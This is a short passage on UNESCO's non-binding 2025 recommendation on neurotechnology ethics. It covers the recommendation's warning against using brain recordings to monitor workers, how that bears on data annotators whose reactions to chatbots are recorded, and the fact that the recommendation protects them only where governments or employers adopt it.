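UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, adopted in November 2025, warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. Recording an annotator's reaction to a chatbot isn't productivity monitoring, but employers could easily use the recordings for that. The recommendation isn't binding, so it protects annotators only where governments turn it into law or employers choose to follow it.
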